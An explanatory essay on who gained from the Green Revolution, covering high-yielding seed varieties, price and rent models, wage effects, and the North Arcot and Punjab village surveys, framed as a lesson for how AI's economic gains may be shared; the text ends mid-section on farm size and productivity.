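# Who gained from the Green Revolution, and what it suggests about who will gain from AI

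## The new seeds, and how the gains from a productivity technology are divided

The Green Revolution was the rapid spread of new wheat and rice varieties, along with the fertilizer and irrigation they needed, across much of Asia and Latin America from the mid-1960s. William Gaud, then head of the US government's aid agency, coined the phrase in 1968. *Green Revolution*, a 2002 brief from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), reports that the new varieties covered about 20 percent of the wheat area and 30 percent of the rice area of developing countries in 1970, and about 70 percent of both by 1990. Yields of the two crops roughly doubled.

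Few people doubt that the Green Revolution increased harvests, but economists and social scientists have argued since the late 1960s about whether the benefits went only to large landowners in well-watered districts or also to small farmers, labourers and people who buy their food. The same question applies to AI, which also lets people produce more at lower cost, and whose gains could go to a few owners or to many users.

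### What the seeds were

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall. If a farmer fertilizes them heavily, the head of grain grows too heavy for the stalk and the plant topples, which agronomists call lodging. Breeders got round this by making the plant shorter. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, describe the two advantages of these "semi-dwarf" plants: they put more of their energy into grain and less into stalks and leaves, and their short, stiff straw could hold up a heavy head. A farmer could therefore apply a lot of fertilizer and get grain in return. Economists call such plants high-yielding varieties, or HYVs. (Some sources prefer "modern varieties", partly because the yields were high only under the right conditions.)

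Hayami and Ruttan (1984), in *The Green Revolution*, stress that the new rice responded fully to fertilizer only where farmers could control the water and keep down the weeds. Fertilizer feeds weeds as well as rice, and the new rice was short, so it lost the competition for sunlight more easily than a tall plant would. In a well-irrigated and well-drained paddy, the new rice could outyield the old even without artificial fertilizer. In a field with an uncertain water supply, it might not respond to fertilizer as expected, so the old varieties, which had survived for generations on little fertilizer and unreliable water, were a sensible choice there. Irrigated land was thus a scarce complement to the seed, meaning something the technology needs in order to be worth using and whose supply cannot grow quickly.

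Fertilizer had been getting cheaper for years before the new seeds arrived, but the old plants could make little use of it. In the Philippines, a tonne of nitrogen cost 2.7 times as much as a tonne of milled rice in the mid-1950s and 2.0 times as much in the mid-1960s, yet rice yields rose only from 1.1 to 1.3 tonnes per hectare. By the mid-1970s the price ratio had risen to 2.3, but yields had reached 1.8 tonnes. Hayami and Ruttan take this as a sign that the lack of a plant able to use the fertilizer had held yields back. Figures for three dates in one country cannot rule out other causes, such as new irrigation, but India's figures follow much the same pattern.

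### Who bred them, and why farmers paid no owner

Two research centres, both funded by the Ford and Rockefeller Foundations and several national aid agencies, did most of the early work. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) opened near Los Baños in the Philippines in 1960. Its breeders made their first successful crosses in 1962 and sent the resulting varieties to national research programmes from 1965. One of them, IR8, became the first rice variety to spread very widely. IRRI also bred rice on a new scale. Gollin and colleagues report that it averaged more than 2,500 crosses a year in its early years, while India's entire national rice programme was apparently making a few dozen a year around 1960.

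The wheat came from Mexico, where the Rockefeller Foundation had supported a breeding programme since the 1940s. Its scientists worked first on resistance to leaf rust, a fungal disease. They began breeding shorter plants in the mid-1950s, when Norman Borlaug crossed Japanese semi-dwarf wheats with Mexican ones. Borlaug took seed to India in 1963. India released two of the Mexican varieties in 1965, and Pakistan did much the same at about that time. By 1970 farmers in South Asia had planted nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheat. In 1967 the Mexican programme became the International Center for Maize and Wheat Improvement, known by its Spanish initials, CIMMYT. The programme's backers wanted to prevent famine, and the US government also feared rural revolutions in Asia and Latin America.

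None of these institutions charged farmers for the right to use a variety. They put their seed in the public domain, and a farmer could save some of the harvest, sow it the next year and get the same variety again. Many HYVs spread from farm to farm in this way, as gifts or small sales. Economists call something like this a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and it is hard to stop anyone from using it.

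Nobody has much reason to pay for a public good. Hayami and Ruttan point out that a typical Asian farm was far too small to recover the cost of a breeding programme from its own bigger harvests. Governments and foundations therefore had to fund the work. Once they had paid for it, no owner of the seed collected a fee from the farmers who used it. But farmers still had to buy or rent fertilizer, pumps and land, often on credit.

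### Whose gains are in dispute

The oldest dispute is over whether large farmers gained more than small ones. Seed and fertilizer can be bought in any quantity, so in principle the technology is scale-neutral, meaning that it gives small and large farms the same proportional gain per hectare. Critics replied that the purchases needed alongside the seed favoured large farmers. They feared that large farmers would hear about the varieties first, be able to borrow to buy fertilizer, and use their profits to buy out smaller neighbours. Tractors would then become worth buying on the bigger holdings, leaving less work for labourers.

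That chain already includes tenants, whose landlords might raise the rent or evict them, and landless labourers, who live on wages. The dispute also covers people who buy food, including most townspeople, the labourers themselves and many farmers whose plots are too small to feed them. It extends to whole places too. Within a country, only the favourable areas had the water control and soils that the HYVs needed. Countries differed in the same way on a larger scale, partly because of which crops their people grew.

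People in this debate often misunderstand each other because they measure different things. Suppose the poverty line is 150, and the new technology raises a landowning family's income from 400 to 600 and a labouring family's from 100 to 200.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gap (rich income divided by poor income) | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Absolute gap (rich income minus poor income) | 300 | 400 |
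| Poverty (families below the line) | 1 | 0 |

The labourers' income is now a larger fraction of the landowners', but the gap in money has widened, and the labouring family is no longer poor. If the landowners' income had risen to 900 instead, the gap would have widened in both proportion and money, and the labouring family would still have crossed the poverty line.

Something like this second combination seems to have happened between regions in Asia. According to IFPRI, the share of Asians in poverty fell from nearly three in five in 1975 to less than one in three in 1995, and the number of poor people fell from 1.15 billion to 825 million even though the population grew by 60 percent. Over the same decades, regional inequality worsened in China, and in India many dry areas made little progress while irrigated ones moved ahead. Other things were also changing in Asia in those years, so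 these figures cannot measure the effect of the seeds.

### From a lower cost to a lower price

Even if every farmer adopts the new seeds, farmers as a group do not keep the whole gain, because the extra grain pushes down the price. Agricultural economists estimate farmers' share of the gain with a fairly simple model of supply and demand. *Science under Scarcity* (Alston, Norton and Pardey, 1995), a manual on evaluating farm research, gives the standard version.

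The model needs three numbers. K is the fall in the cost of producing a unit of grain, as a fraction of the original price. The other two are elasticities, which measure how strongly people respond to prices: e is the percentage by which farmers increase the quantity they supply when the price rises by 1 percent, and n is the percentage by which buyers increase the quantity they want when the price falls by 1 percent. The price then falls by the fraction

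Z = K × e / (e + n)

and buyers receive the share e / (e + n) of the total gain.

Suppose grain sells for 100 and the new seed cuts the cost of a unit by 20, so K is 20 percent. Suppose also that e is 0.5 and n is 0.3. The saving encourages farmers as much as a 20 percent price rise would, so at the old price they would offer 10 percent more grain (0.5 × 20). Buyers do not want the extra grain at that price, so the price falls. Each 1 percent fall leads farmers to offer 0.5 percent less and buyers to take 0.3 percent more, which removes 0.8 percentage points of the surplus. The price must fall 12.5 percent to remove all 10 points (10 ÷ 0.8).

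So the price settles at 87.5. Buyers gain 12.5 on each unit, or 62.5 percent of the saving. Adopters, the farmers who use the new seed, gain the remaining 7.5, since their costs fell by 20 and their price by 12.5. A non-adopter, who sells in the same market but still has the old costs, loses 12.5 on every unit. (Both sides also gain a little on the additional grain, about 2 percent more in this example, which these figures leave out.)

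Buyers did well because demand for a staple food is rather insensitive to price. People do not eat much more rice when it becomes cheaper, so the price has to fall a long way before they buy the extra harvest.

International trade can reverse the result. If a country is too small to affect the world price of grain, its farmers can sell any amount at that price, whether the country exports or imports grain. In that case n is effectively infinite and Z is zero, so adopters keep the full 20, local buyers gain nothing, and non-adopters lose nothing. Alston and colleagues think this case is often the realistic one, because most farm products can be traded and most countries are too small to move the world price.

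It stops being realistic when many countries adopt together, as they did with wheat and rice. The Yale economist Robert Evenson has pointed out that the world price then falls for everybody, so farmers in places without suitable varieties lose income because of seeds that grow elsewhere, while buyers gain almost regardless of where the improvement happened. The same calculation applies to two regions of one country.

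Falling grain prices hurt families less if they eat much of what they grow, as many Asian smallholders did, because they lose nothing on grain they never sell. If a farmer in the example sells only 40 percent of the harvest, adopting brings an average gain of 15 per unit (20 minus 40 percent of 12.5) instead of 7.5, and the loss from not adopting shrinks from 12.5 to 5. Hayami and Ruttan argue on these grounds that small subsistence farmers were better protected from falling prices than large commercial ones. A household that buys more grain than it sells gains from the lower price even if it never plants the new seed.

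The other refinement concerns the example's assumption that the new seed saves the same amount of money on every unit, so that the supply curve shifts down in parallel. If the saving is instead largest on the grain that is most expensive to produce and close to nothing on the cheapest, the curve pivots. The lowest-cost producers then save little but still face the whole fall in price. With the same K, e and n, the manual's formula for a pivot gives farmers as a group a loss of about 2.4 percent of the original value of the crop. Economic theory does not settle which kind of shift is right, and the data rarely do. Alston and colleagues prefer the parallel shift when nothing better is known, which is a reasonable convention, but an estimate of what farmers gained can depend heavily on it.

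The model also assumes that the technology is free, which is a reasonable approximation for the HYVs. When a company owns the technology and charges for it, part of the gain goes to the company. Alston (2010), in *The Benefits from Agricultural Research and Development, Innovation, and Productivity Growth*, found very little evidence on how large that part tends to be.

### Cochrane's treadmill

So far the example compares the market before the seed with the market after everyone has it. In the 1950s the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane developed a theory of the years in between, when only some farmers have adopted a new technology. He called the process the technology treadmill, and Levins (2001) retells the theory in *An Essay on Farm Income*. The first farmer to take up a new technique, whom Cochrane called "Mr. Early Bird", has lower costs and sells at the old price. Others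 copy him, output grows and the price begins to fall. By then the average farmer has to adopt just to keep the income he had before, and some farmers go out of business.

The numbers above show how it works. The price falls in proportion to the share of the crop that adopters grow:

| Share of the crop grown by adopters | Price | Adopter's gain per unit | Non-adopter's gain per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
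| Close to 0% | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 40% | 95 | 15 | −5 |
| 80% | 90 | 10 | −10 |
| Close to 100% | 87.5 | 7.5 | −12.5 |

In every row the adopter is 20 better off than the non-adopter. Each farmer therefore has the same reason to adopt, however many neighbours already have, although every new adopter makes all the others slightly poorer. Survey results also depend heavily on timing. In the first few seasons a handful of farmers will have very large profits, and they will tend to be those with the best information and the easiest credit, but the same village may look quite different ten years later.

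Cochrane expected farmers in general to end up with lower incomes, whereas the adopters in this table finish 7.5 ahead. His result requires a further assumption, such as the pivoting supply curve or land rents that rise until they absorb the remaining gains. How often that happens in practice is unsettled. Dewbre, Lenaerts and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Agricultural Productivity on Farm Income*, tested the pessimistic view with a model of Mexican maize and dry beans. They simulated a 10 percent productivity improvement a thousand times, each time drawing the elasticities and other parameters at random from plausible ranges. Farm income rose in all the maize runs and nearly all the bean runs. This is some evidence against the strongest form of the treadmill, but it comes from a simulation, and the model allows Mexico's grain imports to adjust, which softens the fall in prices.

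An average can also hide which farmers are forced out of farming. *King and Cochrane* (Hutchins and De Marinis, 2025) uses Cochrane's theory to examine why Black farmers' share of US farm operators fell from 14 percent in 1920 to 4 percent in 1969. It links the decline to discrimination in policy on land, education and financial assistance, which farmers need to keep up.

### Wages and land rents

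The simple model gives a single total for "producers" and doesn't show how it is divided among hired workers, tenants and landowners. Yet a labourer's family may care more about wages than about anything else in the calculation.

HYVs generally created work, because a fertilized field needs more weeding and a bigger crop takes more people to harvest. This extra demand raises wages if the number of workers is fixed, because farmers have to compete for them, but if more workers are always available at the going wage, it raises only employment. Hayami and Ruttan put the growth of the farm labour force in South and Southeast Asia at between 1.0 and 2.5 percent a year over the two decades before they wrote, while arable land grew by about 1 percent or less. With more people on much the same land, wages would have tended to fall and rents to rise even without the new seeds. Finding both HYVs and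 falling wages in a village therefore doesn't show that the HYVs lowered wages.

The findings also depend on the period studied. In north India, an early study by Pranab Bardhan found no significant effect of the new seeds on the demand for rural labour. Deepak Lal, looking at a later period, found that real wages had risen significantly in Punjab and other parts of the north, while they were flat or falling in regions with few HYVs. Hayami and Ruttan attribute the difference to the spread of the seeds, because adoption has to be widespread before it can raise wages across a district. This is plausible, although Punjab differed from the other regions in other ways too.

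The remaining gain tends to go to landowners, as an example from Levins shows. Suppose an acre produces $300 worth of corn and costs other than land come to $200, leaving $100 for the farmer and the landlord to divide. One farmer offers $10 in rent, hoping to keep $90. Another would be content with $80 and offers $20. The bidding continues until someone willing to farm for $20 gets the land at a rent of $80. If the price of corn then rises, farmers bid against each other again, and the rent goes up until the farmer is still left with about $20.

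Between 1951 and 1997, net farm income in the United States rose less than threefold, while the income of landlords who did not farm rose tenfold. Part of the landlords' increase probably came from their growing number, as farmers' children inherited land and moved to town, so it does not measure rents alone. Levins blames competition among farmers more than land itself, and thinks farmers could keep more of the gains if they bargained together.

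The same bidding could pass the 7.5 per unit that adopters kept in the grain example to landlords. A tenant on a fixed rent keeps all of it until the landlord raises the rent, and perhaps none of it afterwards. A sharecropper who splits both the harvest and the costs equally with the landlord gets half, or 3.75. A farmer who owns the land keeps the 7.5 even if rents rise. In the small trading country the gain to bid over is 20, so landlords may have the most to collect in the case where the model appears to favour farmers.

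Rents behave this way because a higher price does not create more land. When farmers wanted more seed, they could multiply it in a season or two. Factories could expand to make more fertilizer, and labourers could come from the next district. In each case the extra supply pulled the price back down. The supply of irrigated land with good soil could grow only slowly, through expensive canals and wells, so when the new seeds made that land more valuable, its owners could charge more and faced little new competition. Families who farmed their own irrigated plots kept the increase, but where a few families owned most of the good land, they received most of it.

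## North Arcot, South India: an early verdict and a second survey ten years later

By the early 1970s, many researchers studying the Green Revolution in South Asia believed that it was making poor villagers poorer. Two surveys of the same 11 villages, ten years apart, make it possible to check whether they were right.

### The critics' case

The political scientist Francine Frankel made an early version of this argument in a 1971 book about India's "economic gains and political costs". The economist Keith Griffin made it most forcefully in 1974, after working on Andrew Pearse's United Nations research programme on the new varieties. *Green Revolution And After* (Harriss-White and Harriss, 2007) summarises Griffin's argument that most small farmers could not afford the investment HYVs required, that those who borrowed would probably do so on terms that eventually ruined them, and that labourers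 would lose work and income.

Osmani's *Growth and Entitlements* (1993) later set out the critics' argument step by step. A farmer growing HYVs had to buy seed, fertilizer and water months before the harvest. There was little crop insurance, so farmers bore the risk of an unfamiliar plant themselves, and large farmers could absorb a bad season more easily than small ones. Banks and credit societies preferred large farmers, who were safer borrowers and had more influence over the lenders. The critics therefore expected large farmers to adopt HYVs first.

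The critics expected that once large farmers had adopted the new varieties, falling grain prices and rising fertilizer prices would force neighbours who had not adopted them to sell their land to those who had. These families and evicted tenants would then have to look for farm work as machines reduced the amount available.

A good deal of evidence supported the first link. Osmani notes that until about the mid-1970s, studies almost always found HYVs mainly on large and middle-sized farms. The politics of the time also seemed to fit. In 1969, when communist parties were organising land seizures in the countryside, India's Home Ministry reported on "agrarian tension" there and listed the new farm strategy among the immediate causes. Frankel and others concluded that the Green Revolution might be helping to bring about the communist revolution its American backers had hoped it would prevent.

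### Eleven villages in North Arcot

The Cambridge geographer Ben Farmer wanted to examine such claims in the rice fields, and in 1971 he chose North Arcot, a district in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *The Green Revolution Reconsidered* (Hazell and Ramasamy, 1991) describes the district as poor even for India, with an income of about $95 per person in 1980/81. In the area Farmer studied, the average farm covered 1.2 hectares, and about a third of rural households were landless labourers. The district had many wells and, according to Harriss-White and Harriss, about a tenth of India's electric irrigation pumps in 1974.

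A team from the universities of Cambridge and Madras drew 11 villages at random and surveyed them in 1973/74. They found HYVs on about 13 percent of the rice area, while the official figure was 39 percent. Nanjamma Chinnappa, who analysed the survey, concluded that the technology was not scale-neutral in practice, because farmers with more land had better access to cash, pumps and fertilizer. Farmers who adopted HYVs and the labourers they hired both gained, but the farmers gained about twice as much.

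John Harriss, an anthropologist on the team, lived for a year in Nesal, one of the villages. In *The Green Revolution and Poverty in Northern Tamil Nadu*, Harriss-White (2019) recalls that Harriss found well-off HYV growers who hired labour earned about as good a return as they could have got from moneylending or industry in the nearby town. He also found that families with very little land lived almost as precariously as labourers with none, and that many small farmers depended on cash advances from merchants. He doubted that HYVs would do much for these farmers. The team published its results in *Green Revolution?* in 1977.

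When Harriss went back in 1976, HYVs were already growing much more widely. The older varieties' price premium over HYV rice had shrunk, and breeders had released varieties that suited the area better than IR8.

Hazell and Ramasamy cite a 1978 comparison of farms in several Asian countries, by Randolph Barker and Robert Herdt, that found the same pattern. Small farmers reported more trouble getting credit and fertilizer, but their adoption rate did not differ significantly from that of large farmers, even in villages with very unequal landholdings.

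Osmani attributes this catching-up to lower risk and more credit. Small farmers had watched their larger neighbours harvest HYVs for several years, so the plants were now familiar. With a reliable water supply, harvests of the new varieties also varied less from year to year than rain-fed harvests of the old ones. Lending had expanded too. In Punjab, the north-western state where HYV wheat spread fastest, credit societies lent about as much per hectare as the Indian average in 1960/61 and twice as much by 1977/78. Large farmers still took most of the cheap credit, but some of them lent it on to small farmers at a higher rate. Osmani argues that this relending, which many observers saw as exploitation, helped small farmers to adopt HYVs because the banks were reluctant to lend to them directly. He admits that the evidence from Punjab is largely anecdotal.

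### The second survey

In 1982 a new team, led by Peter Hazell of IFPRI and C. Ramasamy of Tamil Nadu Agricultural University, returned to the same 11 villages. HYVs now covered more than 90 percent of the rice area. The team surveyed 345 households, using the earlier definitions wherever it could, but a severe drought that year cut the district's rice harvest to nearly half its normal size. The team repeated the survey in 1983/84, but it had little money left, so it returned only to the five villages that the drought had hit hardest, which also had the least reliable irrigation.

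The table gives average family incomes in those five villages, in rupees at 1973/74 prices. "Large" means more than 1 hectare.

| Type of household | 1973/74 | 1982/83 (drought) | 1983/84 | Change, 1973/74 to 1983/84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rice farms | 2,764 | 2,809 | 3,268 | +18% |
| Small rice farms | 1,199 | 1,605 | 2,286 | +90% |
| Farms without rice | 1,732 | 845 | 2,032 | +17% |
| Landless labourers | 935 | 912 | 2,102 | +125% |
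| Households outside farming | 1,187 | 792 | 1,837 | +55% |

On these figures, the critics had been badly wrong. The ratio of a large farm's income to a landless family's fell from three to about one and a half, and the difference fell from 1,829 rupees to 1,166. Harriss-White and Harriss, who had both worked on the first survey, accept that on the face of it the second did not support their earlier conclusions.

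Small farms had also closed the gap in yields. In the first survey, large farms across the 11 villages harvested about a third more rice per hectare than small ones. In the five villages, small farms' yields rose from 1.8 to 2.8 tonnes per hectare over the decade, while large farms' yields fell from 2.5 to 2.2, perhaps because late rain damaged the 1983/84 harvest.

Farmers did not keep all of the benefit. Small farms grew 82 percent more rice, but their net farm income rose by only 52 percent. On large farms, rice output rose by 143 percent and net farm income by 24 percent. The price of rice had fallen by 13 percent after inflation, and labour and fertilizer cost more. A separate set of farm accounts for the district shows a pattern rather like Cochrane's treadmill. In ten of the eleven years from 1972/73 to 1982/83, a hectare of HYVs earned more after running costs than a hectare of improved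 local rice, so farmers had good reason to switch. Yet earnings per hectare after running costs showed little upward trend for either kind of rice.

Small farmers' incomes rose by 1,087 rupees a year, with about 35 percent of the increase coming from their own farms and 45 percent from wages and salaries. Any explanation of why these families were better off therefore has to include what happened to wages.

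### Why wages rose when farms needed less labour

HYV rice took about 5 to 10 percent more labour per hectare than the improved local varieties, and on that basis one would expect employment to have grown. But farmers had also bought electric pumps to lift water and machines to thresh grain. On the average rice farm in the five villages, total work on crops fell slightly, from 401 days a year to 386, and the use of hired labour fell by 11 percent, even counting workers on long-term contracts. The critics were partly right about machines. (Tractors were another matter, as nearly all farmers still ploughed with bullocks.)

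Despite this, Hazell and Ramasamy found that real wages for the main farm tasks rose by about 20 percent for men and roughly half as much for women. Wages seem to have risen because the supply of workers shrank even faster than employers' demand for them. Families on large farms had sometimes worked for their neighbours, but by 1983/84 they had almost stopped. Their average earnings from farm wages dropped from 228 rupees a year to 47, while the wages they paid out rose from 424 to 1,331. Small farmers, landless labourers and farmers without rice took over the work. More jobs outside farming, a government-backed expansion of milk production and migration to the towns also gave labourers other ways to earn a living.

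The evidence on wages is weaker than the averages suggest. *Population, Employment, and Wages*, Harriss's chapter in the same book, examines wages village by village, using what farmers actually paid where possible. He calls the evidence "mixed". Between 1973/74 and 1982/83, real wages apparently fell in two of the five villages in the table, Meppathurai and Veerasambanur, and perhaps in a third, Amudhur, although wages looked better after the drought. For Veerasambanur, the book's main wage table shows the real daily wage for ploughing more than tripling over the same period, while Harriss's figures show it falling by about 30 percent. Many farmers had also begun to pay by the job instead of by the day, so a labourer's daily earnings could be above or below the standard rate.

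A 20 percent rise in wages cannot explain a 125 percent rise in labourers' incomes. Labourers must also have found better-paid work or many more days of paid work than in 1973/74. Some of that could reflect a lasting change in the labour market, but some of it was due to better weather.

### How far the income figures can be trusted

Only 732 millimetres of rain fell in 1973/74, against 1,272 in 1983/84. Water stored from earlier years softened the 1973/74 drought, but comparing a dry year with a wet one will still exaggerate the growth in incomes, especially in villages with poor irrigation. But those villages also had the least to gain from varieties that needed reliable water. These two biases work in opposite directions, and we cannot tell from the survey alone which was larger.

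The samples were also tiny. The average incomes for 1973/74 in the five villages come from five large rice farms and fifteen small ones. Those for 1983/84 come from 22 large farms and 11 small ones, and these were different households from those in the first survey. Two or three unusual families could have changed the 18 percent figure substantially.

Another difficulty is that the Green Revolution had already begun by 1973/74. Hazell and Ramasamy think that large farmers had adopted HYVs by then, though this can only have been on part of their land, since the varieties covered 13 percent of the rice area. Any gains from adopting early were therefore already in their 1973/74 incomes. The comparison misses those gains while including the gains of small farmers, so it will tend to make the Green Revolution look more equalising than it was.

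Data on diets provide a partial check, though they come from the same households and the same years. In the five villages, daily calories per person rose by about 51 percent among the landless, 67 percent on large farms and 88 percent on small ones. The landless ate considerably better, but they gained the least in calories, even though they gained the most in income. Harriss-White describes a gloomier field study from 1984, which found that 55 percent of poor households with young children in two villages fell short of even a modest calorie requirement.

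To remove the effect of the weather, Hazell and Ramasamy's team modelled the regional economy with and without the decade's growth in farm output, assuming normal rainfall in both cases. The model suggests that the Green Revolution raised the incomes of farmers and landless labourers by about 30 percent and of households outside farming by about 20 percent. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but they are probably a better guide to the effect of the seeds than the survey's 18, 90 and 125 percent, which include the effects of everything else that changed.

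If everyone in rice farming gained 30 percent, labourers did not catch up, but they became less poor, whereas Griffin expected them to be impoverished. A 30 percent gain on 1973/74 incomes is worth about 830 rupees to a large farm and 280 to a landless family, so the relative gap stays the same and the absolute gap widens by about 550 rupees.

### Land

Some of the survey's figures support the critics' prediction about land. Between 1973/74 and 1983/84, the average area that large rice farms worked in the five villages grew by 63 percent, from 1.5 to 2.4 hectares, while small farms shrank by 14 percent. We would expect this pattern if large farmers were buying or renting their neighbours' fields. The extra land also explains part of the large farms' bigger harvests.

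However, these averages come from the same few households. In the samples, the share of rice farms larger than 1 hectare in the five villages rose from 25 to 67 percent, but when the two teams listed every household, it rose only from 42 to 48 percent. Hazell and Ramasamy attribute most of the increase in the samples to unlucky sampling and warn against applying the farm-size figures to the whole region. Harriss-White reports that Harriss's village work also found little sign that small owners were losing their land or that the dominant farming caste was accumulating more of it. Farms were more often getting smaller as families divided them among their heirs. Larger farms may have become somewhat more common in these villages, but small owners did not lose their land on a large scale.

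North Arcot was a fairly easy test of this part of the argument, though. About 86 percent of the district's farms had 2 hectares or less in 1979, and most of the "large" farmers in the survey would have counted as small in many other places. Few farmers were pure tenants, so landlords had few people to evict. The results show that small owners could catch up with slightly bigger ones, but they are very weak evidence about districts where a few landlords owned most of the land.

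### Spending outside the farm

Part of the case for the Green Revolution was that it would also help people who did not farm. The American economist John Mellor argued in 1976 that when small farmers earn more, they spend much of it on things their neighbours make or do, such as clothes, furniture, building work and transport. These trades use a lot of labour and little machinery, so the spending creates jobs for the poor, who then spend their wages locally. Economists call these effects growth linkages.

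Suppose that 40 percent of any extra income in a district ends up as income for local people outside farming. If farmers earn an extra 100 rupees, tailors, carters and shopkeepers receive 40. Their spending brings their neighbours another 16, the next round adds 6.4, and so on. In total, households outside farming gain about 67 rupees. The total is smaller if people spend more on goods from distant cities or put more in banks that lend elsewhere.

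The team traced these flows with a regional model built on a social accounting matrix, a set of accounts recording who paid whom across 59 branches of production and 10 types of household. They took the district's exports and investment as given and calculated how a bigger harvest would change local production, incomes and household spending. They estimated that each additional rupee of agricultural income generated between 0.87 and 1.18 rupees in the rest of the local economy. Harriss-White points out that the book's conclusions later reduced this to between 0.6 and 0.7. Even the lower figure is large, but models of this type generally rest on the assumption that local businesses can meet new demand without raising their prices, which tends to push the estimate up.

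An earlier study of the Muda River area in Malaysia, by Clive Bell, Hazell and Roger Slade, had found stronger effects on local spending. An irrigation project and HYV rice arrived there together, and real income per person rose by 70 percent between 1967 and 1974. Hazell and Ramasamy report that the incomes of landless rice workers rose by 97 percent, even though farmers had switched entirely to tractors to prepare the land. Landowning households did better still. The indirect gains went disproportionately to households outside farming, many of them already fairly well off, so the extra spending reduced poverty without making incomes more equal. Because the water and the seeds came at the same time, the study does not show how much each contributed.

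Harriss-White and Harriss, who also worked on the second project, doubt that farm spending explains as much of the change in North Arcot as the model implies. They studied businesses in the market town of Arni and found that some of the industries that employed many people there sold mainly to the rest of India, so their growth depended little on local farmers' spending. About a fifth of the district's savings left the district instead of going into local firms. The state was also creating work and income through free school meals, public employment schemes and subsidised loans. They conclude that changes of this kind did more than HYVs to tighten the labour market and so raise wages. If so, labourers in North Arcot did well during the Green Revolution, but only partly because of it. We can't really tell from the available data how large that part was.

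The new jobs were not open to everyone, because businesses in Arni discriminated in many kinds of work against the scheduled castes, the official term for the groups at the bottom of the caste order. Wages rose most easily for people who could threaten to leave, which many of the poorest labourers could not do. Between the surveys, the scheduled castes' share of the population rose in five of the 11 villages and apparently fell in only two. Harriss suggests that this may be partly because they found it harder than others to get work outside the villages.

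A third survey, in 1993/94, covered only three of the villages but recorded who owned what in more detail. Harriss-White reports that between 70 and 80 percent of households there lived mainly from farm labour and had an acre of land or less. Around a third were below the official poverty line. The richest 15 percent or so owned most of the assets and received 85 percent of the loans from banks and other formal lenders. A family needed about 5 acres to be fairly sure of getting such a loan. Small farmers had adopted the new seeds anyway, but twenty years after the first survey most were still borrowing at higher rates from merchants, moneylenders and richer neighbours.

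## Indian farms and landlord districts: where larger owners pulled ahead

North Arcot had few large farms, so it is a poor place to compare how a family with one hectare and a family with twenty fared with the same seed. Punjab, India's leading wheat state, is a better place because it had many more.

### Small and large farms in Punjab

*Income Distribution Effects of Green Revolution in India* (Prahladachar, 1982) reviewed the field studies of the early years. One of them, by Lockwood, Mukherjee and Shand, used government surveys from 1967 to 1970 and divided farmers into ten groups by farm size. Larger farmers were ahead in adopting the new seed, as in most early studies, but in Punjab the gap between the groups shrank each year, and by 1969/70 practically every farmer in all ten groups was using it. Adoption was not yet nearly universal in Haryana, Rajasthan and Bihar, possibly because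 a reliable water supply there often depended on tubewells (drilled wells with a pump), which mainly larger farmers had.

G. S. Bhalla and G. K. Chadha surveyed farms in Punjab and found that the smallest earned about as much per acre as the largest (754.50 rupees against 740.40). According to *Green Revolution: Implication for the Agrarian Structure*, an Indian university text that describes the survey, the main reason was that small farms had irrigation as good as their larger neighbours', which may not have been true in most other states. However, small farmers paid much more than large ones to hire machines. S. S. Sidhu's statistical analysis of HYV wheat in Punjab found that small and large farms had become more efficient by about the same amount.

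In Punjab, the seed worked about as well on small farms as on large ones, but the income gap between them still widened in rupees. At the incomes per acre that Bhalla and Chadha found, a variety that raised income by a third would bring about 630 rupees a year to a family with 2.5 acres and about 6,200 to one with 25.

Studies of farm incomes differ on whether the relative gap grew as well. Prahladachar cites one by Saini that found a marked rise in inequality among Punjab's farmers, and another by Junankar that found a slight fall in Ferozepur district between 1968/69 and 1969/70. Most of this research counted only farm profits, so it missed the wages that were an important part of income for families with the smallest plots.

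### What hired workers received

HYV wheat created work in Punjab. Using data from 150 farms in Ferozepur in 1967/68, Sidhu estimated that farmers growing it wanted about 25 percent more labour at any given wage. Several other Indian studies found that the extra work went more to hired labourers than to the farmer's own family, because farmers had to finish each job faster. Deepak Lal's figures for real farm wages are consistent with this greater demand for labour. Wages were flat or falling in eight of India's 15 states between 1956/57 and 1964/65, but rose enough over the next six years to make up the loss.

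Hired workers received only a small part of the additional income from high-yielding varieties. The economist John Mellor collected 17 comparisons of these varieties with older ones, and in 12 of them hired labour received between 5 and 15 percent of the value of the extra output. This share is a rough measure of how much of the gain was passed on in wages.

In C. H. H. Rao's accounts for Ferozepur in 1968–70, farmers spent considerably more on labour for an acre of HYV wheat or rice than for an acre of a local variety, but the value of the crop rose by much more, so labour's share of it fell. Land's share fell too, but interest and profit grew by more than enough to offset this, and a farmer who owned his land and pump and hired labourers collected rent, interest and profit together. Rao concluded that such farmers gained in absolute terms, and that landless labourers also gained somewhat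 but lost ground relative to the farmers.

Prahladachar argues that labourers would have been worse off without HYVs, because the rural population was growing and people were moving into the districts where the new crops did well. This is quite likely, though nobody can observe what wages in Punjab would have been without the seeds. That migration probably also explains part of the low pass-through, because it kept workers plentiful.

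### From a straight line to a U

Before the Green Revolution, small farms in India generally produced more per acre than large ones, mostly because families put a lot of their own labor into a small plot. Economists call this pattern the inverse farm size–productivity relationship. It was one of the few advantages small farmers had, and some researchers feared that high-yielding varieties (HYVs) would remove it.

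Rao found signs of this in two northern districts. In Muzaffarnagar, in western Uttar Pradesh, the slope of output per acre against farm size was −0.25 in 1955/56, −0.14 in 1966/67 and −0.04 in 1968/69. A slope of zero would mean that size made no difference. In Ferozepur the slope was −0.06 in 1955/56, −0.17 in 1956/57 and −0.03 in 1968/69, so some of the apparent change since 1956/57 may be chance.

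Surjit Bhalla used a survey of 1,772 farm households across India and found that small farms still produced more per acre between 1968 and 1971, but that larger farms were gaining. By 1970/71, similar shares of small and large irrigated farms grew HYVs (62 and 66 percent), but over those three years large farmers had increased the area they planted with HYVs by 63 percent and small farmers by only 13 percent. When asked why they weren't using fertilizer, 48 percent of small farmers and 6 percent of large ones said they lacked credit.

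These studies all end within a few years of the seeds' arrival. Chandio and Bevis (2026), in *Did the Indian Green Revolution Change the Farm Size–Productivity Relationship?*, followed more than 5,000 farm households through surveys in 1971, 1982 and 1999. The surveys oversampled large farms, which are so rare in India that an ordinary sample contains too few of them to study.

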